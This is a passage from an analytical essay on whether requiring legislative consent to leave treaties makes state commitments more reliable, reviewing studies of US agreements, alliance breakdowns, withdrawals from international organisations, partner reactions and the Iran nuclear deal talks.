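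Nyarko anticipated some of this criticism. According to Swaine, Nyarko defends counting planned expiry because governments may choose a short term when they doubt that a promise will last. This is reasonable, but Swaine replies that nobody knows how often this happens or which side had the doubts. An American negotiator who distrusts the other government may also want a short agreement, and its expiry would not be evidence that the United States is unreliable.

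Swaine's broader objection is that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the partner may have withdrawn, both may have agreed to stop, or a new agreement may have replaced the old one. Only an American withdrawal is direct evidence about American reliability. The list can also overstate how long agreements last, because an agreement can stay on it for years after one side has begun to violate it or everyone has forgotten it.

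A long duration may also be a sign that an agreement requires little change. Koremenos contrasts the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date, with a series of fixed-term coffee agreements. She argues that the convention required much less change from the United States, which departed from its free-market principles in the coffee agreements to support Latin American economies. Cohen makes a similar observation about the Disabilities Convention, which supporters promoted as a restatement of existing American law. The White House submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, but it failed to win enough support. Cohen suggests that presidents may be more willing to risk a Senate vote on lower-priority agreements.

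### The same exit for both forms

Even if treaties do last longer after allowing for planned expiry, this could not show the effect of a veto over exit, because presidents could in practice withdraw from both treaties and executive agreements on their own throughout the years Nyarko studied. If the exit rule was the same for both, it cannot explain why one outlasted the other. If Hathaway was right that executive agreements were somewhat harder to leave, they ended sooner despite having stronger protection against exit.

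Some scholars dispute that presidents had this power in law. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress in *Goldwater v. Carter*. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that the fragmented ruling left the constitutional question open. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith think courts might be much more likely to rule on the question if a president left a treaty after Congress had forbidden withdrawal. But Congress had rarely forbidden withdrawal, so a partner judging an American promise between 1982 and 2012 had good reason to assume that the president could end it.

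To measure what a veto over exit adds, researchers would need to compare agreements that were approved the same way but had different rules for leaving. Nyarko compared agreements with much the same exit rules but different approval processes, so his results are better evidence about consent at entry. They still do not show that the Senate's vote caused treaties to last. Presidents and senators may choose the treaty form for agreements that would have lasted anyway. If so, a president could not make a weakly supported agreement last by sending it to the Senate, even if the Senate approved it.

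### Treaties that presidents ended

Several major treaties illustrate how little protection the Senate's consent gives once a president wants to leave.

| Treaty | Senate approval | Exit announced | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 2001 | George W. Bush |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 | 2018 | Donald Trump |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1993 | 2020 | Donald Trump |
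| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992 | 2026 | Donald Trump |

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, by 88 votes to 2, and the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, by 93 to 5. Presidents later left both treaties without asking the Senate to vote again. The INF exit was one of three treaty withdrawals the Trump administration announced in October 2018, according to *Rejoining Treaties*. The others were from a treaty of amity with Iran and a protocol on settling disputes over diplomatic relations.

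Not all of these exits show that the United States is an unreliable partner. It accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, so a partner that keeps its promises might have less reason to fear a US withdrawal. But the president alone decided whether the alleged violations justified leaving.

The INF, Open Skies and climate treaties all date from the period Nyarko studied and were still in force when it ended in 2012, so they count as survivors in the study. A president has since left or moved to leave each of them. Agreements can look secure for decades because no president has wanted to end them.

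The exit from the climate convention is still under way. On 7 January 2026 the White House ordered departments in a memorandum to take "immediate steps" to stop funding and taking part in more than 60 international organisations, including the convention, Inside Climate News reported in *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. Some legal experts told the outlet that it could take months or years to settle whether executive action can lawfully end all these commitments. Under the convention, a withdrawal takes effect no earlier than a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027.

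American participation can stop much sooner than that. The memorandum's instructions on funding and attendance applied at once, while the United States still had all the legal obligations of a member. Even a Senate veto over the formal notice would not have forced the president to send negotiators to the convention's meetings.

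## Whether domestic checks keep states in their commitments

American agreements provide little evidence about the effect of checks on exit, because presidents have been able to withdraw from nearly all of them unilaterally. Political scientists find more variation by comparing countries. Most of their tests concern military alliances, which governments have been making and breaking for two centuries, and some newer ones concern membership of international organisations. On the whole, the tests suggest that democracies keep their formal commitments more reliably than other states do. But a democracy has competitive elections, courts and a free press as well as a legislature, and it is hard to tell which of these explains the difference.

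### How alliances end

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) follows 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In each, the allies had promised to fight, to stay neutral or at least to consult each other in a crisis. Leeds and Savun first determined how each alliance ended.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
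| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 years |
| A member violated it or abrogated it early | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It was still in force in 2001, or a new alliance continued the same obligations | 44 | Not calculated |

The broken alliances had lasted longer on average than those that ended on schedule, so duration is a poor measure of their members' reliability. Koremenos made a similar objection to Nyarko's study of American agreements.

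Leeds and Savun then estimated how features of an alliance changed the risk, at any given time, that a member would break it. They counted a state as a democracy if it scored at least six on an 11-point scale, both when the alliance began and in the year in question.

| Feature of the alliance | Change in the risk of violation |
|---|---|
| One more democratic member | 55% lower |
| A major power allied with a minor power | 59% lower |
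| Promises of cooperation on non-military matters | 62% lower |
| One step up in required peacetime military coordination (three levels) | 102% higher |
| Ratification under constitutional procedures | No significant effect |

The model implies that the risk for an alliance between two democracies is about 80 percent lower than for an alliance with no democracies, but only about 21 of the 304 alliances were between two democracies. The estimates are also imprecise. For alliances with one democratic member, the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the standard error runs from a 24 to a 73 percent reduction in risk. The published version of the study, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), reached the same conclusion about democracy.

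The result on ratification is more relevant to legislatures. About three quarters of the alliances were formal treaties that required ratification, so a body other than the chief executive often had to approve them. The rest were simpler documents, such as executive agreements and exchanges of diplomatic notes. Leeds and Savun found no significant difference in how often governments broke the two kinds of agreement. They had expected governments to break the ratified treaties less often, because a chief executive could not reverse them as easily.

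This result is weak evidence that ratification has no effect. The best estimate is a 20 percent lower risk of violation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 percent lower to 48 percent higher. Ratification could therefore have had a substantial protective effect that the study was too small to detect. Members also seemed to renegotiate ratified treaties less often, by an estimated 60 percent, but this estimate is uncertain too (p < 0.10). If both best estimates are right, ratification did more to prevent allies from jointly adapting an alliance than to prevent one of them from violating it.

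### What counts as breaking an alliance

The study's definition of violation is broader than treaty exit, since it includes failing to carry out a major provision as well as abrogating an alliance before its scheduled end. A legislature's veto over exit could prevent at most some of the abrogations. Letting an alliance expire without renewing it did not count as a violation.

The study also did not try to identify which ally was at fault, because each usually blamed the other. When an alliance between a democracy and a dictatorship survived, the democracy may have been reluctant to break it, or the dictatorship may have valued a democratic ally more.

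Legislatures have particularly little control over treaty violations that need no new law. A government may need the legislature to pass a statute before it can detain suspects without trial, but police can torture a prisoner in secret without a legislative vote. Both actions may violate a human rights treaty the state has signed. A strong legislature might therefore prevent some violations but not others, even while the country formally remains a party to the treaty.

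### When a new leader has different supporters

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied how leadership changes affected bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They focused on new leaders who drew support from different domestic interests than their predecessors. These changes were associated with early abrogation of alliances in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies. This is evidence against the concern that frequent elections make democracies worse at keeping long-term promises.

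*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the comparison to other kinds of foreign policy. Democracies were again steadier than nondemocracies in their alliances, and also in their UN General Assembly votes and use of economic sanctions. In trade, however, both kinds of state were more likely to change course when a leader with different supporters took over.

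These results are encouraging for a democracy's partners, but they do not show that legislatures were responsible. Leeds and Mattes offer two explanations. The way democracies choose leaders gives a new leader less incentive to change policy, and the rules for making policy give the leader less opportunity to do so. Only the policymaking rules resemble a veto. Under the first explanation, if candidates from every major party need the votes of people who like an alliance, the winner will probably keep it even with full legal power to leave.

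The UN votes suggest that incentives explain much of democracies' reliability. Governments normally instruct their diplomats in New York without asking the legislature, so a legislative veto is unlikely to explain why those votes stay consistent. If incentives are the main reason, democracies should be less reliable on any issue where the parties' voters want opposite things. The result on trade may be an example, though it could have other causes.

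### Evidence that democracies are no more reliable

Political scientists who judged alliances by whether members intervened in wars, rather than by how long the alliances lasted, reached the opposite conclusion, that democracies are less reliable allies. This can be true even if democracies rarely abrogate alliances, because staying in an alliance during peacetime may require little of a leader, while a leader who joins an ally's war can lose soldiers and votes.

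An alliance can survive even when one ally gives the other little help. Kenya had a defence pact with Ethiopia but did not actively take part in the 1977–78 war between Ethiopia and Somalia. The two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so Leeds and Savun treat it as having continued. A researcher who asked whether Kenya fought would classify the case differently.

Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, also question whether democracy itself makes states more reliable allies, because the conditions that allow a state to become democratic may also make its alliances easier to keep. They used a split-population model, which estimates separately whether a case is at risk of an outcome and whether the outcome occurs among the cases at risk. Once they also modelled how states develop, democracies were no more reliable as allies than other states. Alliances formed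 during conflicts were especially unreliable.

The studies reach different results partly because they examine different promises. The findings on abrogation are more relevant to a partner that mainly needs a state to remain a formal member, while the findings on war are more relevant to one that needs the state to make sacrifices to fulfill its commitment.

### Withdrawals from international organisations

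Leaving an international organisation resembles treaty exit more than breaking an alliance does, because members often leave by giving notice under the organisation's charter. Such exits are uncommon. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) uses a dataset of 488 withdrawals since 1914. The same scholars' earlier statistical work, which covered 493 organisations since 1945, documented about 200.

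That earlier work linked withdrawal mainly to geopolitical factors, namely exits by other states and a gap between a state's foreign policy preferences and those of other members. The level of democracy in the country and in the organisation came next. Nationalism, which some observers blame for the recent exits, had not been the key driver in the past.

These findings are a reason to expect less from a legislative veto. If a country's interests have diverged from those of the other members, its legislators may want to leave as much as its president does.

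The two scholars did not count a state as having left if it stopped attending meetings, withheld its contributions or sent lower-ranking officials. A state whose legislature blocked every formal exit could therefore have a perfect record in the data while hardly taking part.

A domestic veto on exit might also weaken a state's bargaining position. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals are often strategic and temporary, and that states often use them to seek changes in an organisation. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied the charters of organisations created between 1945 and 2014. They found exit clauses more often where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where every member has a veto. They argue that states which expect to lose votes want the right to leave as insurance, because the threat to use it gives them more influence.

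A government that needed its legislature's approval to leave an organisation would find it harder to threaten to leave, at least if other members expected the legislature to refuse. States that expect to lose votes in an organisation may therefore prefer an executive who can withdraw the state quickly. The other members would benefit from a legislative veto, since they could count on the state to stay.

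### Why the comparisons can mislead

States with strong domestic checks sign different agreements from other states. Mansfield and colleagues found that countries with more veto players are less likely to sign trade agreements. The agreements that such states do sign probably have wider support than average, and might have lasted without any check on exit.

The agreements also differ in content. Research on alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 found that democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise to consult rather than to fight, and a promise to consult is easier to keep. Their defence pacts were also more likely to limit the circumstances in which members had to help.

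Democracies could appear more reliable than other states just because they sign different kinds of pacts. Suppose, as an invented example, that all states eventually break 5 percent of their consultation pacts and 20 percent of their defence pacts. Democracies sign 80 consultation pacts and 20 defence pacts, while other states sign 20 consultation pacts and 80 defence pacts. Democracies then break 8 of their 100 alliances and other states break 17, even though both groups break each kind of pact at the same rate.

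Leeds and Savun's main model controls for several features of an alliance, including ratification and military coordination, but not for whether the members promised to fight or only to consult. Some of the 55 percent reduction they attribute to democracy could therefore come from promises that were easier to keep. They acknowledge that their research design cannot separate the effect of an alliance's terms from the effect of the circumstances that led governments to choose them.

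Selection can also hide a safeguard's real benefit. Negotiators may add safeguards where they most fear a violation, which may be one reason alliances with more military coordination broke down more often. If legislators demanded a veto over exit only for the treaties a future president was most likely to leave, those treaties might end sooner than others even though the veto had prolonged many of them.

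The small number of exits also makes it hard to detect whether these rules work. Suppose countries that require legislative consent to exit had accounted for 5 percent of all memberships in international organisations since 1945 (many of these rules are recent). If the rule had no effect, these countries would be expected to account for about 10 of the 200 withdrawals. If it halved their rate of withdrawal, the expected number would be about 5. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be 5 or fewer withdrawals about 6 percent of the time, so researchers could easily miss an effect this large. They would also have to allow for differences in region, wealth and foreign policy, which would make the estimate even less certain.

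General measures of domestic checks also do not reflect Tsebelis's point that a legislature adds no constraint when it agrees with the executive. A country's democracy score or a simple count of its institutions with veto power can stay the same when the president's party wins control of the legislature. Averaging over periods of unified and divided government could make a check look moderately effective even if it is very effective under divided government and ineffective otherwise.

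Weyrauch's *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* addresses this more directly by examining the parties in government. He argues that a government decides whether to leave an organisation based on how much domestic opposition it expects. In theory, coalitions could make exit either less or more likely. Partners that disagree may block it, but a small fringe party may force the others to accept it, and the parties can share the blame.

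### Measuring the exit rule itself

Whether the legislature must consent to exit is a narrower question than whether a country is democratic, how it ratified an agreement or how many parties govern it. It also differs from whether a treaty has an exit clause, which Daßler and colleagues measured.

Some of the data needed for a direct test already exist. Researchers could match Verdier and Versteeg's data on domestic withdrawal rules with records of exits. It would be better to compare the same country before and after it adopted a consent rule than to compare countries with and without one, which would leave most of the selection problem in place. Some constitutions require consent only for treaties on listed subjects, so researchers could also compare listed and unlisted treaties within a single country, although the listed ones are probably more important.

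Even a good record of completed exits would miss some of the rule's effect. South Africa revoked its notice to leave the International Criminal Court, so its case would not appear in such a record. Other leaders may never have proposed an exit because they expected the legislature to refuse. Daßler and colleagues similarly warn that an exit clause may have an effect even if nobody uses it, because powerful members may treat weaker ones better if the weaker ones could leave. To find the exits that a legislative veto deterred, researchers would need evidence of what governments wanted, from cabinet papers, party manifestos or interviews with officials.

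## Whether partners discount promises that one leader can revoke

A state can get better terms from a rule that keeps it in its treaties only if other governments know about the rule and expect it to hold. They should then offer less to a state whose leader can withdraw unilaterally, or ask that state for more in return. This is called partner discounting. In the three-term example, a partner would give up as much as 2.19 for a promise if the legislature blocks half of exits, but only 1.53, about 30 percent less, if a president can revoke it alone.

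Direct evidence would come from comparing two offers that differ only in who can end the deal. A researcher could describe an arms agreement to officials in a partner country, telling half of them that the American president can withdraw alone and the other half that Congress has to agree. The terms, the president, the majority in Congress and the notice period would be the same for both groups. If officials were willing to concede more when Congress had to agree, the exit rule would be the reason. A similar test could come from a historical case in which a state changed its exit rule during a negotiation while the same government stayed in office.

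None of the main studies compares how partners treat promises that one leader can revoke with how they treat promises that need others' consent to revoke. Some measure how other states behave after a treaty exit, and others use surveys to measure how foreign publics react to American politics. In a few negotiations, a partner seems to have asked for protection against the next president.

### How other states react to an exit

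If other states conclude from a treaty exit that a state's promises are unreliable, they should be less willing to make agreements with it. Schmidt tested this in *Damaged Relations* using the United Nations' treaty records. Between 1945 and 2010, states deposited 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and withdrew 1,430 times. In 572 of those withdrawals, one state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit makes others more likely and governments might adjust their behaviour before the later exits happen.

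Schmidt counted how many treaties each state ratified in a year that the departing state had already joined. He then compared fellow members of the abandoned treaty with states outside it, before and after the announcement of the exit. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (change among members) − (change among non-members)

In the paper's illustration, members ratify an average of 1.5 treaties with the departing state before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, while the average for non-members falls from 1 to 0.5. The effect is (0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1), or half a treaty fewer per member. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in treaty-making. Schmidt also matched each member with non-members that were similar in power and level of democracy and had a similar record of treaties and trade with the departing state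 over the previous four years.

Fellow members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the seven years starting with the exit. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent after four years. These figures come from the working paper, and the 7.9 percent figure also appears in the abstract of the *American Journal of Political Science* article. An average treaty had about 25 members, which without an exit would together have deposited 368 ratifications alongside the state in seven years. After an exit the expected number falls to 339, or roughly one treaty fewer per member, so other states cooperate a little less with the state that left but do not isolate it.

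Non-members did not react measurably. Members' ratifications had not been falling before the exit, which makes it less likely that the exit was only a symptom of deteriorating relations.

Schmidt attributes the effect to direct experience of a broken commitment rather than to a general reputation. Every government can learn of an exit from the public record, but only fellow members have to defend the treaty and deal with the consequences. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention. Exits from economic and security agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while those from environmental and human rights agreements did not. France's allies knew of its plans before it left the agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it. They could have done so without changing their estimate of French reliability.

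Schmidt's 7.9 percent result is therefore weaker support for partner discounting than it appears. If members had inferred from an exit that the state's promises were easy to revoke, non-members should have inferred it too, but they did not react. This does not rule out discounting, however. A government that already knows an American president can leave treaties unilaterally learns nothing about the rule when one does. It may have been discounting American promises for decades, which a comparison of the years before and after an exit would not show. To find such a permanent discount, researchers would have to compare states with different exit rules.

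Ratification counts also do not measure the terms of a treaty. A state that joins a treaty with dozens of members may care little that one of them once left another treaty. Partners could adjust their terms more precisely in bilateral agreements, but Schmidt had to leave these out because the records usually do not show which side ended them.

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, the chapter on costs in *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025), links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. A state that leaves is also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. Risk analysts work for private firms, and the whole General Assembly elects the Council's temporary members, so these penalties do not come only from governments that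 the exit directly affected. This is in some tension with Schmidt's finding that non-members did not react. One possible reason for the difference is that analysts and voters in the General Assembly lose little by penalizing a country, while a government that refuses a useful treaty also hurts itself.

The two scholars found that the material losses were limited, at least for economic organisations. They had expected this, partly because states choose which organisations to leave and can find substitutes. The political turmoil that led to an exit might also explain some of the worse risk ratings.

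Neither Schmidt's main analysis nor the book's separates exits that a legislature approved from those a leader ordered alone. The comparison would be useful, but it is not obvious which kind partners should punish more. A leader's solo exit shows that the state's promises depend on one person, but a state is less likely to rejoin under its next leader if the legislature voted to leave, because the vote shows broad opposition to the agreement.

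Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that about half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later return to it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under President Reagan and returned in 2003 under George W. Bush. It left again in 2018 under Trump and returned in 2023 under Biden. In 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect at the end of 2026. Partners who know this history may treat an American exit as temporary, but they have little reason to expect the next return to last.

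An easy exit can even lead partners to offer more. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave NATO, and according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas other members then sped up increases in defence spending that they had agreed in 2014. He also threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. In 2019 its members agreed to changes that lowered costs for the United States, which then cancelled its exit before the waiting period ended. Members of an existing organisation may have arranged their defence or their postal systems around American participation, so losing it would hurt them. A government considering a new agreement does not yet depend on American participation in this way and can refuse to join. The power to withdraw unilaterally may therefore help a president win concessions within an existing agreement but make a new one harder to get.

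### How foreign publics judge a divided United States

Survey experiments can isolate one feature of a country's politics, which is difficult with historical cases. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed 2,000 UK adults in October 2018. She prompted people to think about US polarization and measured how this changed their view of the United States as a partner.

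The prompts damaged respondents' willingness to enter future partnerships and their view of American global leadership more than their trust in existing commitments. People did not expect the United States to abandon its current security promises. Myrick also found that policy disagreement between the parties did more harm than dislike between their supporters, which fits her explanation that people expected American foreign policy to become less predictable. She considers Britain a difficult test because its people have settled views of the United States and the two countries have a long history of security cooperation.

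One of Myrick's explanations for why polarization could deter partners is close to the argument about exit. If the political parties want different policies, the next president is more likely to abandon an agreement, so an ally may decide that the initial effort is not worthwhile. A second is that Congress may never approve a new treaty. Respondents who became less interested in future agreements could have had either problem in mind. A legislative veto over exit would reduce the risk of abandonment but might make Congress less likely to approve a treaty.

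Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, came closer to testing the effect of checks, because they varied polarization and control of Congress separately. In August 2024 they surveyed about 6,000 people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked respondents to imagine an American government in 2028, and randomly varied which party held the presidency, which controlled Congress, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, and whether the public was highly polarized. Government was divided if different parties held the presidency and Congress.

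Respondents then said how favourably they would view this government and whether its promise to protect their country against nuclear threats was reliable. (The Americans answered the second question about promises to allies.)

| Feature of the imagined government | Change in favourable views | Change in belief that the promise is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |
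| Very partisan president | −14.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Divided government | −8.7 points | −4.0 points |
| Democratic majority in Congress | +4.1 points | No significant effect |
| Democratic president | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Respondents trusted the United States less under divided government, which seems to count against the claim that checks reassure partners. A legislature's veto over exit constrains a president most when the other party controls the legislature.

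The estimates also imply that, on average, respondents did not think a Democratic Congress made a Republican president more reliable. Under a Republican president, replacing a Republican majority with a Democratic one both changes the party that controls Congress and divides the government, so the two effects are added together. For favourable views, the effects are +4.1 for a Democratic Congress and −8.7 for divided government, a net fall of 4.6 points. For the reliability of the promise, the estimate for a Democratic Congress was an insignificant +0.2, and the net effect is a fall of 3.8 points.

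But the survey was about a promise that requires action. In their written answers, respondents worried that a divided government would be slow, fail to agree on anything, or be too weak to offer reliable protection. When someone attacks an ally, a deadlocked government breaks its promise by doing nothing. If leaving a treaty requires the consent of both branches, though, the same deadlock keeps the government in the treaty, which is what would make a veto over exit effective.

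The result still matters for treaties because most of them require more than continued membership. A partner may also depend on the other state to pay for inspections every year or to respond to a violation by a third country. Divided government could make that partner less worried about a sudden exit but more worried that the state will fail to do these other things.

Respondents also expected a divided government's foreign policy to be slightly more hawkish, by 2.2 points, and slightly less moderate, by 1.6 points, contrary to the textbook view that divided government moderates policy. Webley-Brown and Sukin note that presidents who face a hostile Congress tend to issue more orders on their own authority. Someone who knew this might reasonably think the president is less constrained under divided government.

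Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Webley-Brown and Sukin calculated their margins of error by grouping respondents by country, which can make results look more certain than they are when there are only five countries. A simpler calculation that treats respondents as independent gives a standard error of at most about 1.3 points. The 4-point effects are about three times that, so they are probably real. Divided government also lowered confidence that the United States would prevent a nuclear attack on NATO members, but only by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

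A smaller survey in June 2025, under a different president, gave broadly similar results. It covered 1,590 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, which announced the published article in April 2026, polarization undermines trust in the United States whichever party controls the White House or Congress.

An experiment on the exit rule would not need to be much bigger. A researcher would need about 4,900 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between people who read that the president can withdraw from a treaty alone and people who read that Congress must agree. Randomly varying which party controls Congress as well would show whether requiring Congress's agreement reassures people only under divided government, as the theory predicts, but that test would need a larger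 sample. A survey of officials would be more informative, because ordinary respondents may never have thought about who can end a treaty and face no consequences for a wrong answer.

All but one of these surveys covered allies, partners or Americans. The exception, Myrick and Wang's *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024), used an experiment in China to test whether awareness of American polarization makes people favour a more assertive Chinese foreign policy. Myrick and Wang also checked whether rival governments became more hostile to the United States after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Neither test produced robust evidence that polarization emboldens rivals. This is reassuring about aggression, but a rival that sees no opportunity to attack may still refuse a long-term bargain or demand more for it. Arms control depends on what rivals think of each other's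 promises, which the experiment did not measure.

### What negotiators have asked for

Governments rarely publish how much they would have conceded for a safer promise, but they sometimes ask for one. In a much-cited example, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko supposedly rejected a congressional-executive agreement during the talks on the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II). On this account, Moscow wanted a promise that two thirds of the Senate had approved.

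But Swaine found that American senators forced the change of form. Even if the Soviet Union had asked for it, as in the original account, the episode would be poor evidence about exit, because the Soviet Union would have been seeking a more demanding vote at entry and not a limit on leaving.

The Soviet Union gained little from SALT II's treaty form because the Senate never approved the treaty. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to postpone its consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits. Until President Reagan abandoned those limits in 1986, the Soviet Union had only a promise that a president could drop at will.

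The nuclear deal with Iran is a better case, because American senators warned Iran about the exit rule in advance. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators published an open letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda. Four months later, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

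Partners sometimes reach an agreement even when they know that one leader can revoke the other side's promise. Iran may have discounted the American promise and still found the bargain worthwhile. A partner that doubts a promise can also make concessions that it can take back. The deal required Iran to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but let it store them instead of destroying them. There were other reasons to want storage, however, and the terms alone do not show that the senators' letter or the American exit rule led to it.

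Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Schmidt uses the reactions to illustrate how members and non-members differ. The remaining parties expressed disappointment and confirmed their own commitment, and Iran's president claimed that the exit had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the exit made the deal hard to continue. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but pointed out that Trump had long promised it. Turnbull apparently saw the exit as one president's policy and was not surprised by it.

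When the Biden administration tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. The administration answered that it could not bind a successor. Biden did make a promise about his own conduct. In an October 2021 joint statement with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, he committed the United States to stay in full compliance as long as Iran did.

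In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Iranians could not accept a head of state's statement as a guarantee after what had happened in 2018. He suggested that the Western countries' parliaments or their speakers, including the US Congress, issue a political statement declaring their commitment to the deal.

This negotiation comes closer to direct evidence than any other discussed here, because a partner identified dependence on one leader as the problem and asked for the legislature's involvement. But the political statement Amir-Abdollahian suggested would not have given the legislature a veto over exit, so a later president could still have left. It could only have shown Iran how widely American politicians supported the deal, and an accurate picture would have been discouraging. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators, including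 every Republican, had voted to advance a resolution against the deal.

That vote also suggests that a consent rule might have achieved little in 2018. Republicans then controlled both houses, so Trump might well have won approval to leave. Some Republicans had by then said they would rather tighten the deal than abandon it, and a required vote would have given them some leverage, but Iran would have been unwise to count on them.

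The demand for guarantees may also have been partly tactical. It was popular in Iran, it put the blame for the deadlock on Washington, and it gave Iran time to advance its nuclear programme. The talks stalled in September 2022 with other disputes unresolved, including an international investigation of uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites. The public record does not show what Iran would have conceded for a guarantee, so nobody can calculate how much it discounted an American promise without one.

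Iran still negotiated with the United States after Trump left the earlier nuclear deal. It opened new talks with him in April 2025, and Israeli and American attacks on Iran interrupted them in June. A partner's distrust may affect what it asks for in a negotiation more than whether it negotiates.

### The leader, the party or the rule

Partners could be reacting to a particular president rather than to the law that lets presidents leave. Turnbull's comment and the pattern of American exits both fit this explanation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas wrote for Good Authority, a political science website, that until 2026 the United States had withdrawn from 18 international organisations, and never from more than two in one year. Trump's January 2026 announcement covers six such organisations, along with 60 less formal bodies. The president's legal power to leave hardly changed in recent decades,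 so it cannot explain why the exits cluster under one president.

In *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Allied Assurance*, Dodge (2024), a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes how allies prepared for Trump's possible return. Foreign experts interviewed for the study associated polarization with unpredictable American decisions. After Trump became the Republican nominee in 2024, more articles appeared on "Trump-proofing" American alliances. The allies agreed that NATO would take over much of the coordination of aid to Ukraine, and some governments, reportedly including Britain's, cultivated contacts in both presidential campaigns. These steps were hedges against an election result. An ally worried only about the legal rule that lets one leader revoke a promise would have hedged just as much in other years.

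Dodge herself thinks the focus on Trump is a mistake, because his approach reflects a wider American reluctance to pay for foreign involvement. Opinion polls lend some support to the idea that the risk belongs to a party as well as a person. The figures come from *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*:

| Agreement | Republicans who supported leaving | Democrats who opposed leaving |
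|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 67% | 80% |
| Iran nuclear deal | 51% | 84% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 73% | 74% |

A partner that read these polls would have reason to make its offer depend on which party was likely to win. Yet respondents in Webley-Brown and Sukin's survey trusted the United States no less under a Republican president than under a Democratic one. They trusted it less under a very partisan president of either party. Foreign publics may therefore be judging leaders by how extreme they are rather than by their party. But the survey described an unnamed president in 2028, so it could not measure how much of the distrust in real negotiations is about Trump in particular.

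Explanations based on leaders and rules partly overlap, because a veto is valuable only to a partner that fears someone will want to leave. Suppose again that the legislature would refuse half of the exits that presidents want. If the chance of a president wanting to leave is 30 percent per term, the veto cuts the risk of exit by 15 percentage points. If the chance is 5 percent, the veto cuts the risk by only 2.5 points, and a partner might sensibly ignore it. We would therefore expect discounting to rise and fall with American elections even if partners understood the exit rule perfectly. The theory predicts, more specifically, that a hostile candidate should alarm partners less when the legislature can block an exit.

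NATO offers a rough test because Congress changed the rule for US withdrawal without a change of government. In December 2023 it passed the law that forbids a president to leave the alliance without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. If the legal rule had been the allies' main worry, they should have relaxed somewhat in 2024, but the hedging Dodge describes came after the law. Trump's nomination was alarming allies at the same time, so the hedging might have been even greater without the law. Many allies were also rearming mainly because of Russia.

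The allies also had good reasons not to rely on the law. The courts had not ruled on the Justice Department's claim that presidents alone decide on withdrawal, and even a valid law would only keep the United States formally in the alliance. NATO's members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each decides for itself what help to send, so a president could stay in the alliance and send very little.

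## Implementing laws that outlast a treaty

Implementing laws place duties on a country's own companies, citizens and officials, and those duties may continue after the country has left the treaty. The NATO law, by contrast, restricts only withdrawal.

An implementing law can outlast a treaty because the two create separate obligations. A state owes its treaty obligations to other states, and the executive can end them by giving notice. The implementing law is a domestic statute, which Helfer points out the executive cannot repeal in most countries. If a president withdraws from a treaty that bans a chemical, the statute implementing the ban therefore keeps the chemical illegal at home until the legislature votes to allow it.

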